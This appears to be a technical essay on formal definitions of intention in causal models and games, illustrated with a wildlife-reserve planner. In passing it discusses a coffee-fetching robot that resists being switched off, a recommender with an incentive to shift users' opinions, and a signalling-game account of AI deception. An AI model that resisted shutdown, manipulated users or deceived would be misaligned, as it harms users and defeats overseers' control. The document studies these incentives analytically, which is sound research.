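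Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve Daniel's problem by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. They argue that people often compare their plans with doing nothing or with what everyone expects of them, and that a small reference set also saves computation. They would add other options that seem appropriate from some reasonable point of view, such as society's. But doing nothing is not always the default. If the reserve had culled its animals every year, the default might be the cull itself. A plan cannot be in its own reference set, so someone would then have to choose another comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. Later work has kept this flexibility. Ward and colleagues use a reference set of policies, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the definition to several interacting agents, uses a set of alternative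 decisions "under consideration".

Including every alternative avoids having to choose among them. In the table, this makes the deaths, the population and the cost each intended on their own, the same sensible result we got from two alternatives. But the planner sometimes gives up the cull for an unexpected reason. If it is sure that 800 animals will die anyway, its best option is to remove habitat, which scores −800. This prevents 500 births, which together with the 800 deaths empties the reserve. If it is instead sure that the population will be 200, its best option is to treat the survivors' disease, which scores −500.

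The planner abandons the cull in both cases, and the definition does not distinguish between them. Yet the planner stops reducing numbers and starts improving lives when the population is guaranteed, whereas it removes the remaining animals too when the deaths are guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an intended set as one that leaves the agent with "no further motivation to perform" the action. After 800 guaranteed deaths, the planner has no further motivation to perform the cull, but it is just as motivated to reduce the population as before.

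### When the planner does not intend its own aim

Minimality causes a different problem when one effect leads to two benefits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Sander Beckers. A student can study, which lowers her utility by 1. If she does, she will get good grades, worth 10, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10. Studying has a total utility of 19, and not studying has a utility of 0.

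If she were sure of the job but not of the grades, not studying would score 10, so she would still study. If she were sure of the grades, the job would follow and not studying would score 20, so she would stop studying. The grades are therefore a minimal set by themselves. The grades and the job together are not a minimal set, because guaranteeing the grades is enough to stop her from studying. According to the definition, she does not intend to get a job, although it is half of what she gains by studying.

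The planner has the same problem if each animal in the remaining population also takes up land worth 1 unit:

U = −(wN + N + 0.5K + C)

The cull now scores −1250 and doing nothing scores −4000. Let S be the suffering of the remaining animals, wN, which is 600 after the cull. If an intervention fixes S at 600 but leaves all 1,000 animals in place, doing nothing scores −1600, so the planner would still cull to reduce the land charge. If the intervention instead fixes the population N at 200, both the suffering and the land charge fall. Doing nothing then scores −800, so the planner would no longer cull. N is therefore a minimal set by itself, and no minimal set contains S.

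The definition therefore implies that the planner intends a smaller population but does not intend less suffering, even though reducing suffering was the whole purpose of building it. Before the land charge, the planner did intend less suffering, because fixing S at 600 would have made doing nothing score −600. The planner gives suffering the same weight as before, but because it now has a second reason for the cull, the definition no longer counts less suffering as something it intends.

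Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the model needs another variable, the student's sense of accomplishment, which follows from her good grades. If the 10 units come from this feeling instead of from the grades themselves, guaranteeing both the feeling and the job stops her from studying, while guaranteeing only one does not, so she intends to get the job after all.

For the planner, the extra variable would be the land charge. If an intervention fixes suffering at 600 and the land charge at 200, doing nothing scores −800 and the planner gives up the cull. Doing nothing scores −1600 if only suffering is fixed and −3200 if only the land charge is fixed, so fixing either one alone is not enough to make the planner give up the cull. The two variables therefore form a minimal set, and the planner intends both less suffering and a lower land charge. It still intends the smaller population, because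 population remains a minimal set by itself.

The repair is more convincing here than in the original example, because the land charge is a real item in the reserve's accounts, whereas a student might value good grades for their own sake, without any separate feeling of accomplishment. It also suggests a general rule, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not state, that each term of the utility function should have its own variable. This rule would give reasonable answers for smaller land charges too. At 0.5 units per animal, the cull scores −1150, and fixing the suffering alone makes doing nothing score −1100. The planner would then give up the cull, so it does not intend the saving on land. The saving becomes an intended effect above 0.5625 units per animal. At that charge, the land saved is worth 450 units, exactly what the cull adds in pain and expense, so any higher charge would justify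 the cull without the reduction in suffering.

But the rule depends on how the modeller writes the utility function. The first two terms, wN + N, can be combined into (w + 1)N. A modeller who did this would have one variable for the total burden of the remaining animals and no way to separate suffering from land. The planner would make the same choices in every situation, but whether it intends to reduce suffering would depend on whether the modeller had combined the terms. For an agent whose preferences nobody has written down, there are no terms to count.

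### The cost of checking every set

In the reserve, one can find the minimal sets by hand, because the six variables (deaths, births, average suffering, cost, population and the pain of dying) form only 2⁶, or 64, sets. Fifty variables would form more than a thousand trillion. Checking a single set can also be slow, because it is minimal only if every smaller set inside it fails.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This would make it one of the hardest problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, and probably harder than NP-complete problems. The reason is that the question asks whether there is a set such that all of its smaller subsets fail. Deciding whether one event caused another has a similar form. According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*,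 Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause. But the complexity changed when Halpern and Pearl slightly revised the definition, so the similarity makes the conjecture about intention plausible but doesn't prove it.

The worst case may be rare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that only a few outcomes usually matter to an agent, so the search could be limited to sets of at most k variables. The work would then grow as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables and actions. With 50 variables and a limit of three, there are 20,875 sets, which a computer can easily check. But the limit can miss intended outcomes. If a planner had four separate reasons for a cull, each sufficient on its own, only a set containing all four would remove its motivation, and a search limited to sets of three would classify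 all four as unintended.

Uncertainty also adds computation, because one must calculate expected utility for each set over all the situations the agent considers possible. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) implemented Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, which comes from the same 2018 paper as their definition of intention. Hammond and Belle note that the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of variables, although one can skip those with zero probability. Twenty independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million situations.

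Ward and colleagues say that checking every minimal subset is infeasible in practice, so when they apply their revised definition to a trained game-playing program, they guarantee a single outcome and see whether the program changes its behaviour. If it does not, that outcome alone was not a sufficient reason for the program's behaviour, but it could still be one of several reasons, like the smaller population in the licensed cull.

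## Ward and colleagues' definition: intended outcomes and instrumental goals

Minimal sets identify which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to take. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot surgeon, an example from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). The robot operates on a patient with a brain tumour, who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The robot intended to affect whether the patient survived, but the same would be true of a robot that intended the patient to die.

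The guarantee test can separate the two results if we apply it to outcomes instead of variables. If the patient were certain to survive without surgery, the robot would have no reason to operate. Guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery gives the robot no new reason to hold back, because that is already the case. The robot therefore intended the patient to survive and did not intend the death.

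Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict about their own surgeon by requiring that an intended value be the best one possible. Ward and colleagues drop that requirement and define what it means to *intentionally cause* an outcome in a *setting*, which is one complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables. For the robot, the tumour might come out cleanly in one setting but not in another.

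### Definition 6

The new definition uses what Ward and colleagues call a *contextual intervention*, which guarantees an outcome in some settings but not in others. It fixes a variable in specified settings, and the variable follows its usual equation in all other settings.

Let π be the policy the agent follows and REF(π) the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. Under Definition 6, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

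(1) Some set Y of variables contains O. Each variable in Y has its own list of settings, and e is on the list of every variable in O.

(2) EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; each variable in Y as under π, in its listed settings only) for at least one policy π̂ in REF(π)

(3) Condition (2) no longer holds if we remove any variable from Y or any setting from a list.

Condition (1) allows an agent to have several reasons, as the larger set O′ did in the 2018 definition. Condition (2) is the guarantee test, now limited to the listed settings. Condition (3) requires both the variables and the settings to be minimal.

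Ward and colleagues explain the second kind of minimality with a spy who sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters a minefield, the spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened without the signal. Guaranteeing the result in those settings gives the spy nothing new, so condition (3) removes those settings from the list.

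When the result of every plan is certain, as in the reserve's original table, there is only one setting. Definition 6 then works much like the 2018 definition of intending to affect a variable. The planner still intends both the deaths and the decline when we compare the cull with doing nothing.

Even there, one difference in wording could matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the agent to prefer its plan to every reference alternative whenever anything less than the whole set of outcomes is guaranteed. Condition (3), read literally, concerns only the alternative policy that satisfied condition (2). On that reading, the philanthropist Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, because together they form a minimal set relative to doing nothing, and adding a second programme to the reference set cannot change this. The planner that removes habitat likewise intends both the 300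 deaths and the 500 prevented births, whether or not sterilization is in the reference set. Ward and colleagues' appendix supports this reading, since it restates the older definition relative to a single alternative.

### A mild winter and a harsh one

To illustrate the settings, suppose the planner must decide in autumn whether to cull, before knowing how harsh the winter will be. With probability 0.2 the winter is harsh and leaves 200 animals whatever the planner does. We assume that deaths caused by the winter are painless. With probability 0.8 the winter is mild, and all 1,000 animals survive unless the planner culls. Culling means shooting 800 animals in either case, so K is now the number of animals shot, including those that a harsh winter would have killed anyway.

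| Plan and guarantee | Mild winter | Harsh winter | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cull | −1050 | −1050 | −1050 |
| Do nothing | −3000 | −600 | −2520 |
| Do nothing, N = 200 guaranteed if mild | −600 | −600 | −600 |
| Do nothing, N = 200 guaranteed if harsh | −3000 | −600 | −2520 |
| Do nothing, K = 800 guaranteed if mild | −1000 | −600 | −920 |
| Do nothing, K = 800 guaranteed if harsh | −3000 | −1000 | −2600 |

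Guaranteeing a population of 200 in mild winters is enough to make the planner give up the cull. Guaranteeing it in harsh winters makes no difference, because the weather already guarantees it. The planner therefore intentionally causes the decline in mild winters but not in harsh ones.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a value (Definition 4.8) does not make this distinction. The planner intends to affect N, and 200 is the only value N can take after a cull, so it is trivially the best one. Under this definition, the planner therefore intends a population of 200 in both winters, including the one in which it has no influence over the population.

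Ward and colleagues raise two objections to Definition 4.8. The first is that an agent can count as intending an outcome it cannot influence. The second is that an agent may not count as intending an outcome that was plainly its reason for acting, merely because something better was possible.

They illustrate both definitions with a program that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. The user will watch any video that is addictive or matches their taste. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program even more utility. This is the best possible outcome, though the program cannot cause it. Under Definition 4.8, the program therefore intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep. Under Definition 6, it intentionally causes the user to watch when its choice of video brings this about, but not when the user "watches" while asleep.

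The second objection also applies to the cull that might kill 600 or 800 animals, depending on how well the marksmen shoot. Definition 4.8 implies that the planner intends 800 deaths, so if the marksmen kill 600, the planner did not intend that result.

Definition 6 handles this better. Suppose there is no harsh winter and the two results are equally likely, so the cull has an expected utility of −1300. Doing nothing scores −2000 if we guarantee the deaths only in the setting where the marksmen shoot well, and −2250 if we guarantee them only where they shoot badly. If we guarantee both results, doing nothing scores −1250, so the planner gives up the cull. Both settings therefore belong on the list, and the planner intentionally causes 600 deaths in one and 800 in the other.

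### Two difficulties with settings

In the winter table, Definition 6 also implies that if the winter turns out to be harsh, the planner did not intentionally cause the deaths of the 800 animals it shot. Deaths in a harsh winter gave it no reason to cull. With a reliable forecast, it would have culled only before mild winters, which would have raised its expected utility from −1050 to −960. Even so, it would be strange for the weather after the cull to determine whether the planner had intentionally killed the animals it shot.

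*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* includes the requirement that intent not depend on success. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets it because it uses the agent's beliefs, not what actually happens. The list of settings does depend on beliefs and is fixed in autumn, but whether the actual setting is on the list depends on the winter. Anyone judging the decision to shoot should probably ask whether the planner expected to cause the deaths intentionally in at least one setting it thought possible. The planner did expect this in the setting with a mild winter.

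A second difficulty comes from minimality. Suppose mild winters are either dry, with probability 0.75, or wet, with probability 0.05, and the rain makes no difference to the animals. If we guarantee a population of 200 in dry mild winters alone, doing nothing scores −720, which already beats the cull, so condition (3) removes wet winters from the list. Guaranteeing the population in wet winters alone gives −2400, which is far too low to beat the cull. The planner then intentionally causes the decline if the mild winter is dry but not if it is wet, although the cull has the same effect in both.

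This happens because the cull has drawbacks that doing nothing lacks, so doing nothing can score higher before we have guaranteed the smaller population in every mild winter. If the cull were painless and had no other drawbacks, it would score −600, and doing nothing could match it only if we guaranteed the smaller population in every mild winter, including wet ones. Since most real plans have some drawbacks, the verdict about an unlikely setting can depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities.

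### Intention and causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's causal model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause if a different decision would have led to a different outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. The proof relies on minimality. If the agent's decision made no difference to an outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would be redundant, and condition (3) would remove that guarantee.

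The words "in its own causal model" matter because an agent can cause an outcome it wants without realizing it. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because in his model of the world the pedestrian was somebody else.

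Ward and colleagues use the theorem to show that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under all its policies. This corollary settles the harsh winter case, but it is slightly too strong. Suppose the planner can either do nothing or cure a disease. The cure lowers average suffering from 3 to 2 but would let the population grow to 1,500, so the plan also includes contraception to hold it at 1,000. The whole plan costs 300 and scores −2300.

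If the planner does nothing, the population is also 1,000, and the score is −3000. Guaranteeing a population of 1,000 therefore changes nothing. Guaranteeing only the cure lets the population grow to 1,500, so doing nothing still scores −3000. If we guarantee both, doing nothing scores −2000, and the planner gives up its plan. Under Definition 6, the planner therefore intentionally keeps the population at 1,000, even though the population is the same under both policies. That seems right, because it added the contraception for this purpose.

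The theorem still holds in this example. If we hold the disease fixed as cured and remove the planner's decision, the population rises to 1,500, so the decision is an actual cause of its staying at 1,000. The corollary must be narrowed to outcomes that the agent's choice cannot affect by any route, which still include the harsh winter.

### What the graph can rule out

Two further theorems connect intention to the arrows of the causal graph. According to the first, the *soundness* theorem, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. Otherwise, either the decision cannot affect the outcome or the outcome cannot affect the agent's utility, and guaranteeing the outcome would be redundant.

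Suppose the cull frightens visitors in a neighbouring park, but the planner's utility does not depend on them. No path runs from the visitors' fright to U, so the planner cannot intend that fright, whatever numbers we put into the model. Excluding such variables also shortens the search for minimal sets. If a model has 50 variables but only ten lie on a path from the decision to utility, we need to consider 1,024 sets instead of more than a thousand trillion.

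The *completeness* theorem covers the other direction. For any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend an outcome on that path. Ward and colleagues prove this by giving each variable on the path the same high or low value as the one before it, and keeping every other source of utility constant. The agent can then gain utility only through that path, so it intends every step.

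The theorem does not imply that the agent intends every variable on a path in our particular model, because a path is necessary for intention but not sufficient. In the reserve, a path runs from the plan to the deaths, then to the pain of dying, then to U. But the planner does not intend the pain, because guaranteeing it would only make doing nothing worse.

A cruel planner could have the same graph and differ only in the sign of one term. Suppose it counts the pain of dying as a gain, so that the cull scores −250. Doing nothing scores −600 if we guarantee only the smaller population and −2600 if we guarantee only the pain. If we guarantee both, doing nothing scores −200, which is higher than the cull's score, so the cruel planner intends both. An auditor who knows the graph but not the equations cannot tell the two planners apart.

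### Instrumental control incentives

The same graphical condition had already appeared in work on the incentives that an objective creates. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) wanted to predict which parts of its environment an agent might use to raise its utility. Under their definition, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its influence on X, taken separately from its other effects, would change its utility.

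To find out, we start with an optimal plan and give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. Everything that does not depend on X stays as it was. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy π\*, some d changes the expected utility:

EU(π\*; X as under d) ≠ EU(π\*)

For the reserve's original table, the cull is the optimal plan, with a score of −1050. The next table shows the result of replacing one value at a time with its value under another plan, alongside the verdict on intention when doing nothing is the only alternative.

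| Variable | Replacement value | Cull's new score | Incentive? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000, as if doing nothing | −3450 | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths | 0, as if doing nothing | −3050 | Yes | Yes |
| Pain of dying | 0, as if doing nothing | −650 | Yes | No |
| Cost | 0, as if doing nothing | −1000 | Yes | No |
| Average suffering | 2, as if treating disease | −850 | Yes | No |
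| Prevented births | 800, as if sterilizing | −450 | Yes | No |

The planner has an instrumental control incentive on every variable in the table. It would gain from controlling the pain separately, but only by eliminating it. The incentive exists whether utility would rise or fall, so it does not show which outcome the planner wants or why it chose the cull. Everitt and colleagues consider Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' earlier notion of intention more refined in this respect, because it picks out only what determines the agent's best policy, but they also consider it incompletely formalized.

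An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence the variable. The planner would benefit from being able to choose a harsh winter, since it could then do nothing and score −600. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has *value of control*. But no plan affects the weather, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on it and, by the soundness theorem, cannot intend it.

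Ward and colleagues regard the shared criterion as evidence that their definition captures *instrumental goals*, things an agent pursues for the sake of something else. For their coffee-fetching robot, these include resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before it has the coffee. The criterion alone is weak evidence, since the unwanted pain in the cull also satisfies it. Condition (2), under which the robot would stop resisting if it were sure to stay switched on, provides better support. The deaths in the cull also meet this condition.

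The concept of an incentive is useful even when nobody knows the exact utilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that the arrows in the graph often follow from the design of a system and its objective, so one can check for a path before the system runs. In their example, a program recommends posts to maximize clicks. The graph has a path from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. They add that the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. Later work on path-specific objectives tries to remove such incentives by changing what the system optimizes.

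### One decision, a known model and direct intent

Definition 6 covers agents that make a single decision. It can still apply to a planner that culls every year if the planner chooses one policy for all the years at the start. Ward and colleagues rely on this single choice to satisfy another requirement of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, that an agent intends the results of its future actions only if it has committed to those actions. A planner that can reconsider each autumn makes several decisions, and Ward and colleagues leave that case to future work.

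The definition also assumes that we know the agent's causal model and utilities. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version for agents whose beliefs nobody can inspect. We might also be able to infer the causal model and utilities from the agent's preferences. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) cites an earlier result by Halpern and Piermont showing that this is possible if the agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms. To do this in the reserve, we would have to find out how the planner ranks situations that no plan has produced, such as a population of 200.

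Programs that learn only by trial and error may have no causal model to assess. Ashton and Franklin use Duff's account, which says that someone acts with an intention if they want a result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program's reward might stand in for wanting, but they suspect that "belief" is the wrong word for a program that cannot tell whether a result is possible from its current state.

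An agent's model may be wrong. Halpern and colleagues retell the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People started breeding cobras, many of which escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor's model presumably contained no breeders, so under Definition 6 he intended fewer cobras and did not intend the rise. He learned of his mistake, but Halpern and colleagues also describe *steady states*, in which an agent's best action keeps producing evidence that fits its false beliefs.

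The reserve's planner could get into such a state. Suppose every winter is harsh enough to leave only 200 animals, with or without a cull, but the planner believes that without a cull there would be 1,000. It culls each autumn and counts 200 animals each spring, as it predicted, so it keeps its belief. By Definition 6, it intentionally causes the decline every year, even though in reality it causes no decline. This is possible because the theorem about actual causation applies only within the planner's own model.

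Definition 6 covers only *direct intent*, which means aiming at an effect as an end or a means. The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers effects that an agent does not aim at but that are almost certain to follow. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes oblique intent.

Researchers have not agreed on this or any other definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes formally defining intention as an open problem, and quotes the textbook authors Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who call the attempt "the road to hell". It lists Ward and colleagues' account among recent contributions but bases its own on an older tradition that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Its definition applies to agents in Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards.

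*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This could reverse the verdict on the reserve. Suppose an engineer builds the planner to reduce suffering and never considers that it might do so by reducing the population. The planner still intends the decline when it chooses the cull, because it would not choose the cull if the population were guaranteed to be 200 anyway. But the decline was not one of the engineer's reasons for designing the planner that way, so it was not intentional at the level of design.

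## Plans that work through other agents

The reserve's planner has so far acted alone, but many plans work by getting someone else to act. Instead of sending marksmen, the planner could pay a landowner to drain a wetland. The landowner has his own aims and would behave differently if his circumstances changed. In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that judging the responsibility of groups would require combining causal models with game theory. Five years later, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* combined the two in the *structural causal game*.

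A structural causal game is a causal graph with several agents. Each agent has its own decision variables and utility, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The decisions have no equations until the agents pick their policies. The game then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as before. One usually assumes that the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

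We can test what one agent in a game intends by applying the guarantee test to that agent's utility while holding the other agents' policies fixed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* illustrates this with two warehouse robots. The first fills orders and, if it hurries, has a one in three chance of breaking something. The second can patrol and repair any damage, but patrolling has an even chance of obstructing the first robot. The second robot gains 6 points if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 point if it patrols. When the first robot hurries, patrolling scores 5 on average and staying put scores 4. If everything were guaranteed to end up in good repair, staying put would score 6, which beats patrolling, so the second robot intends the repairs. Guaranteeing the obstruction would not change its score, so it does not intend to obstruct the first robot.

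### A signal meant to change a decision

An agent sometimes intends another agent's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives an example using a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, an earlier paper by Ward and others. The definition is close to Definition 6.

A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. A target sees which it does and then decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

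In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The target cannot do better, because a signaller that defends is strong nine times out of ten. Sahbane and colleagues compare the signaller's policy with the honest policy, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Target's behaviour | Score if strong | Score if weak | Expected utility |
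|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Attacks after a retreat | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | Attacks after a retreat | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest | Never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The signaller would prefer to be honest if the target were certain not to attack, so it intends the target not to attack. Under Definition 6, the signaller intentionally causes this outcome only when it is weak, because a strong signaller defends under both policies.

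Sahbane and colleagues also count this as deception. The weak signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, and the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, while the signaller does not believe this. They define belief by behaviour too. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

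### The planner and the landowner

Suppose the planner's utility is −3N minus its spending, where N is the population. It can offer a landowner 20 units to drain a wetland, which would cut the population from 1,000 to 200. Draining costs the landowner 10, and he receives the money only if he drains. His best policy is to drain if he gets the offer and not otherwise. If the planner makes the offer, its utility is −620 and the landowner earns 10.

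| Guaranteed effect | Planner's score without an offer | Landowner's score if he refuses the offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3000 | 0 |
| Population of 200 | −600 | 0 |
| Payment of 20 | −3020 | 20 |

If the population were sure to fall to 200, the planner would make no offer and score −600. It would do the same if the landowner were sure to drain the wetland for nothing. The planner therefore intends both the draining and the decline, although it never touches the animals. The landowner would still drain the wetland if the decline were certain, because refusing would earn him nothing. He would refuse if he were sure of the money, so he intends only to get paid, even if he knows exactly what destroying the habitat will do to the animals.

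The terms of the contract can change this. Suppose the planner promises 20 units if the population falls to 200, whatever the cause. If the decline were certain to happen anyway, the landowner could collect the money without draining and earn 20 instead of 10. He now intends the decline as a means to the payment, although he does the same work for the same money.

The planner intends the decline under either contract, so paying someone else to do the work does not remove its intention. The planner may also be to blame. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* suggests that if a change to one agent's decision leaves another with only one rational response, and that response causes a bad outcome, the first agent may be at least somewhat to blame.

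### Who knows about the guarantee

In the guarantee test, we suppose that an effect is certain. With several agents, we must also decide whether the other agents know this and whether they can change their plans.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes *post-policy* interventions, which happen after the agents have chosen their policies, from *pre-policy* interventions, which the agents know about when they choose. In one of its examples, a firm's hiring system can see whether a worker went to university but not whether the worker is lazy. If someone secretly forces the worker to go, the system treats the degree as before. If a lottery decides who goes, and the firm knows this, the degree is no longer evidence of whether the worker is lazy. If lazy and hard-working applicants are equally common, the system's best policy is then to hire everyone.

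The same distinction can reverse the verdict on the landowner. In the example of the contract that pays for draining, suppose the population is certain to fall to 200. If the planner does not know this, it still makes the offer, and the landowner drains the wetland. If the planner does know, it has no reason to pay, so it makes no offer. Draining would then cost the landowner 10 units and earn him nothing, so he leaves the wetland alone. He has given up his plan because the decline was guaranteed, so the guarantee test implies that he intended the decline. This seems wrong, because he only wanted the money and gave up his plan because the planner did not offer it.

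The formal definition avoids this verdict only because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality applies the guarantee to the alternative and not to the plan. For an agent acting alone, applying it to the plan as well would change nothing, since the plan produces the effect anyway. In this game, however, the planner can react, so applying the guarantee to the plan lowers the landowner's score for draining from 10 to −10. The inequality compares 10 with 0, so he does not intend the decline. A test based on what he would actually do under the guarantee would compare −10 with 0 and find that he does intend it.

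We can also specify separately for each agent whether it knows about the guarantee. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, note that earlier work made each intervention visible either to all the agents or to none. They extend the theory so that each agent can respond to only the interventions it sees. They apply this to the design of rules and incentives, but it also suits the guarantee test well. If only the agent whose intention we are testing knows about the guarantee, the landowner does not intend the decline and the planner does. Holding every other agent's policy fixed gives the same result here.

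Holding the other agents' policies fixed can give the wrong answer when they chose those policies in response to the agent's own. Mishra and colleagues discuss *commitment*, where an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game begins. Suppose the planner publicly commits to paying, and the landowner, knowing this, adopts a policy of draining. If we hold his policy fixed, he drains even in the alternative where the planner never commits. The planner would then score −600 without committing, which is better than the −620 it scores by committing, so it appears to have had no reason to commit and to have intended nothing by it. To get a sensible answer, we have to let the landowner respond to the planner's alternative policy but not to the guarantee.

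### More than one equilibrium

A game can have several equilibria, and the agents' preferences may not determine which one they reach. The hiring game has three kinds of equilibrium. The worker's expected utility is 5 when no worker goes to university, 3.5 when every worker does, and 4 when hard-working ones go half the time and lazy ones never do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore answers a causal question with a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, although one can also assign probabilities to the equilibria.

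This affects intention as well. Suppose two owners each hold half of a wetland. Draining one half costs its owner 8, and the land stays dry only if both owners drain. Dry land is worth 12 to each of them. Both will drain, and gain 4 each, if each expects the other to drain, but neither will if each expects the other to do nothing, so both outcomes are equilibria.

The planner can set up a scheme that pays 10 to each owner who drains. Draining is then worthwhile for each owner whatever the other does, so both drain and the population falls to 200. A donor also gives the planner 50 units for running the scheme. The planner's score is −600 − 20 + 50 = −570. Whether the planner intends the decline depends on what the owners would have done without the scheme.

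| Guaranteed effect | Score without the scheme, if neither owner would drain | Score without the scheme, if both would drain |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3000 | −600 |
| Population of 200 | −600 | −600 |
| Grant of 50 | −2950 | −550 |
| Population and grant | −550 | −550 |

If neither owner would have drained without the scheme, the planner gives up the scheme only when it is sure of both the smaller population and the grant, so it intends both. If they would have drained anyway, it gives up the scheme once it is sure of the grant alone, so it does not intend the smaller population. The planner's scheme, preferences and result are the same in both cases.

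Since intention depends on an agent's beliefs, the relevant equilibrium is presumably the one the planner expected. If the planner was unsure, we can use its probabilities. It intends the decline if it thought there was more than a 1 in 120 chance that neither owner would drain without the scheme, because above that threshold the risk of leaving 800 more animals in the wetland outweighs the scheme's 20-unit penalty.

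An outsider may find it hard to tell what the planner expected. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* assumes that all agents know the structure of the game, and suggests that this more objective view may suit an arbiter or system designer judging intentions. But even an arbiter who knew all the payoffs in this example would not know which equilibrium the planner expected.

### A decline that nobody intends

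A population can also collapse without anyone intending it. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishers fail to limit their catch. None of them limit it, so the stocks collapse and nobody can fish the following year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten fishers and the stocks collapse if more than two take a full catch. A full catch is worth 5 units, a limited catch is worth 2, and a collapse costs each fisher 6. If the other nine all take a full catch, each fisher scores −1 by doing the same and −4 by holding back. Guaranteeing the collapse changes neither score, so no fisher intends it. Guaranteeing a fisher the income from a full catch raises the score for holding back to −1, the same as for taking a full catch, so each fisher intends to get that income.

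It is also hard to blame any one fisher. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, and they reduce it if the alternative would have been burdensome. A fisher who is certain that the others will overfish makes no difference to the collapse and gets no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it disconcerting that every fisher could get much less than an equal share of the blame. If we treat the fishers as a single agent, that agent could have prevented the collapse, so its degree of blame is close to 1.

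Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame among its members using an earlier measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern. An agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other choices that would have to change before the agent's choice decided the outcome. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch before each of the other six became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the fishery, seven others would have to hold back, so each fisher's responsibility is 1/8. These shares add up to more than 1, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the exact division to further research.

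*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) converts a causal model into a game in which agents choose their actions in stages. It shows that a group's actions caused an outcome in this sense if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it while everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. Any eight of the ten fishers could have saved the stocks by holding back while the other two carried on, but no seven could have, so a cause consists of the actions of eight fishers together.

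Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car with a distracted driver. A detection system signals an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. Both systems caused the car to avoid a collision, because switching off either one would have led to a crash. Similarly, the planner could have prevented the decline by making no offer, and the landowner by refusing, so both caused it. But under the contract that paid for draining, only the planner intended it. Kerkhove and colleagues' model has no utilities, so it cannot represent this difference, although they note that one could add them.

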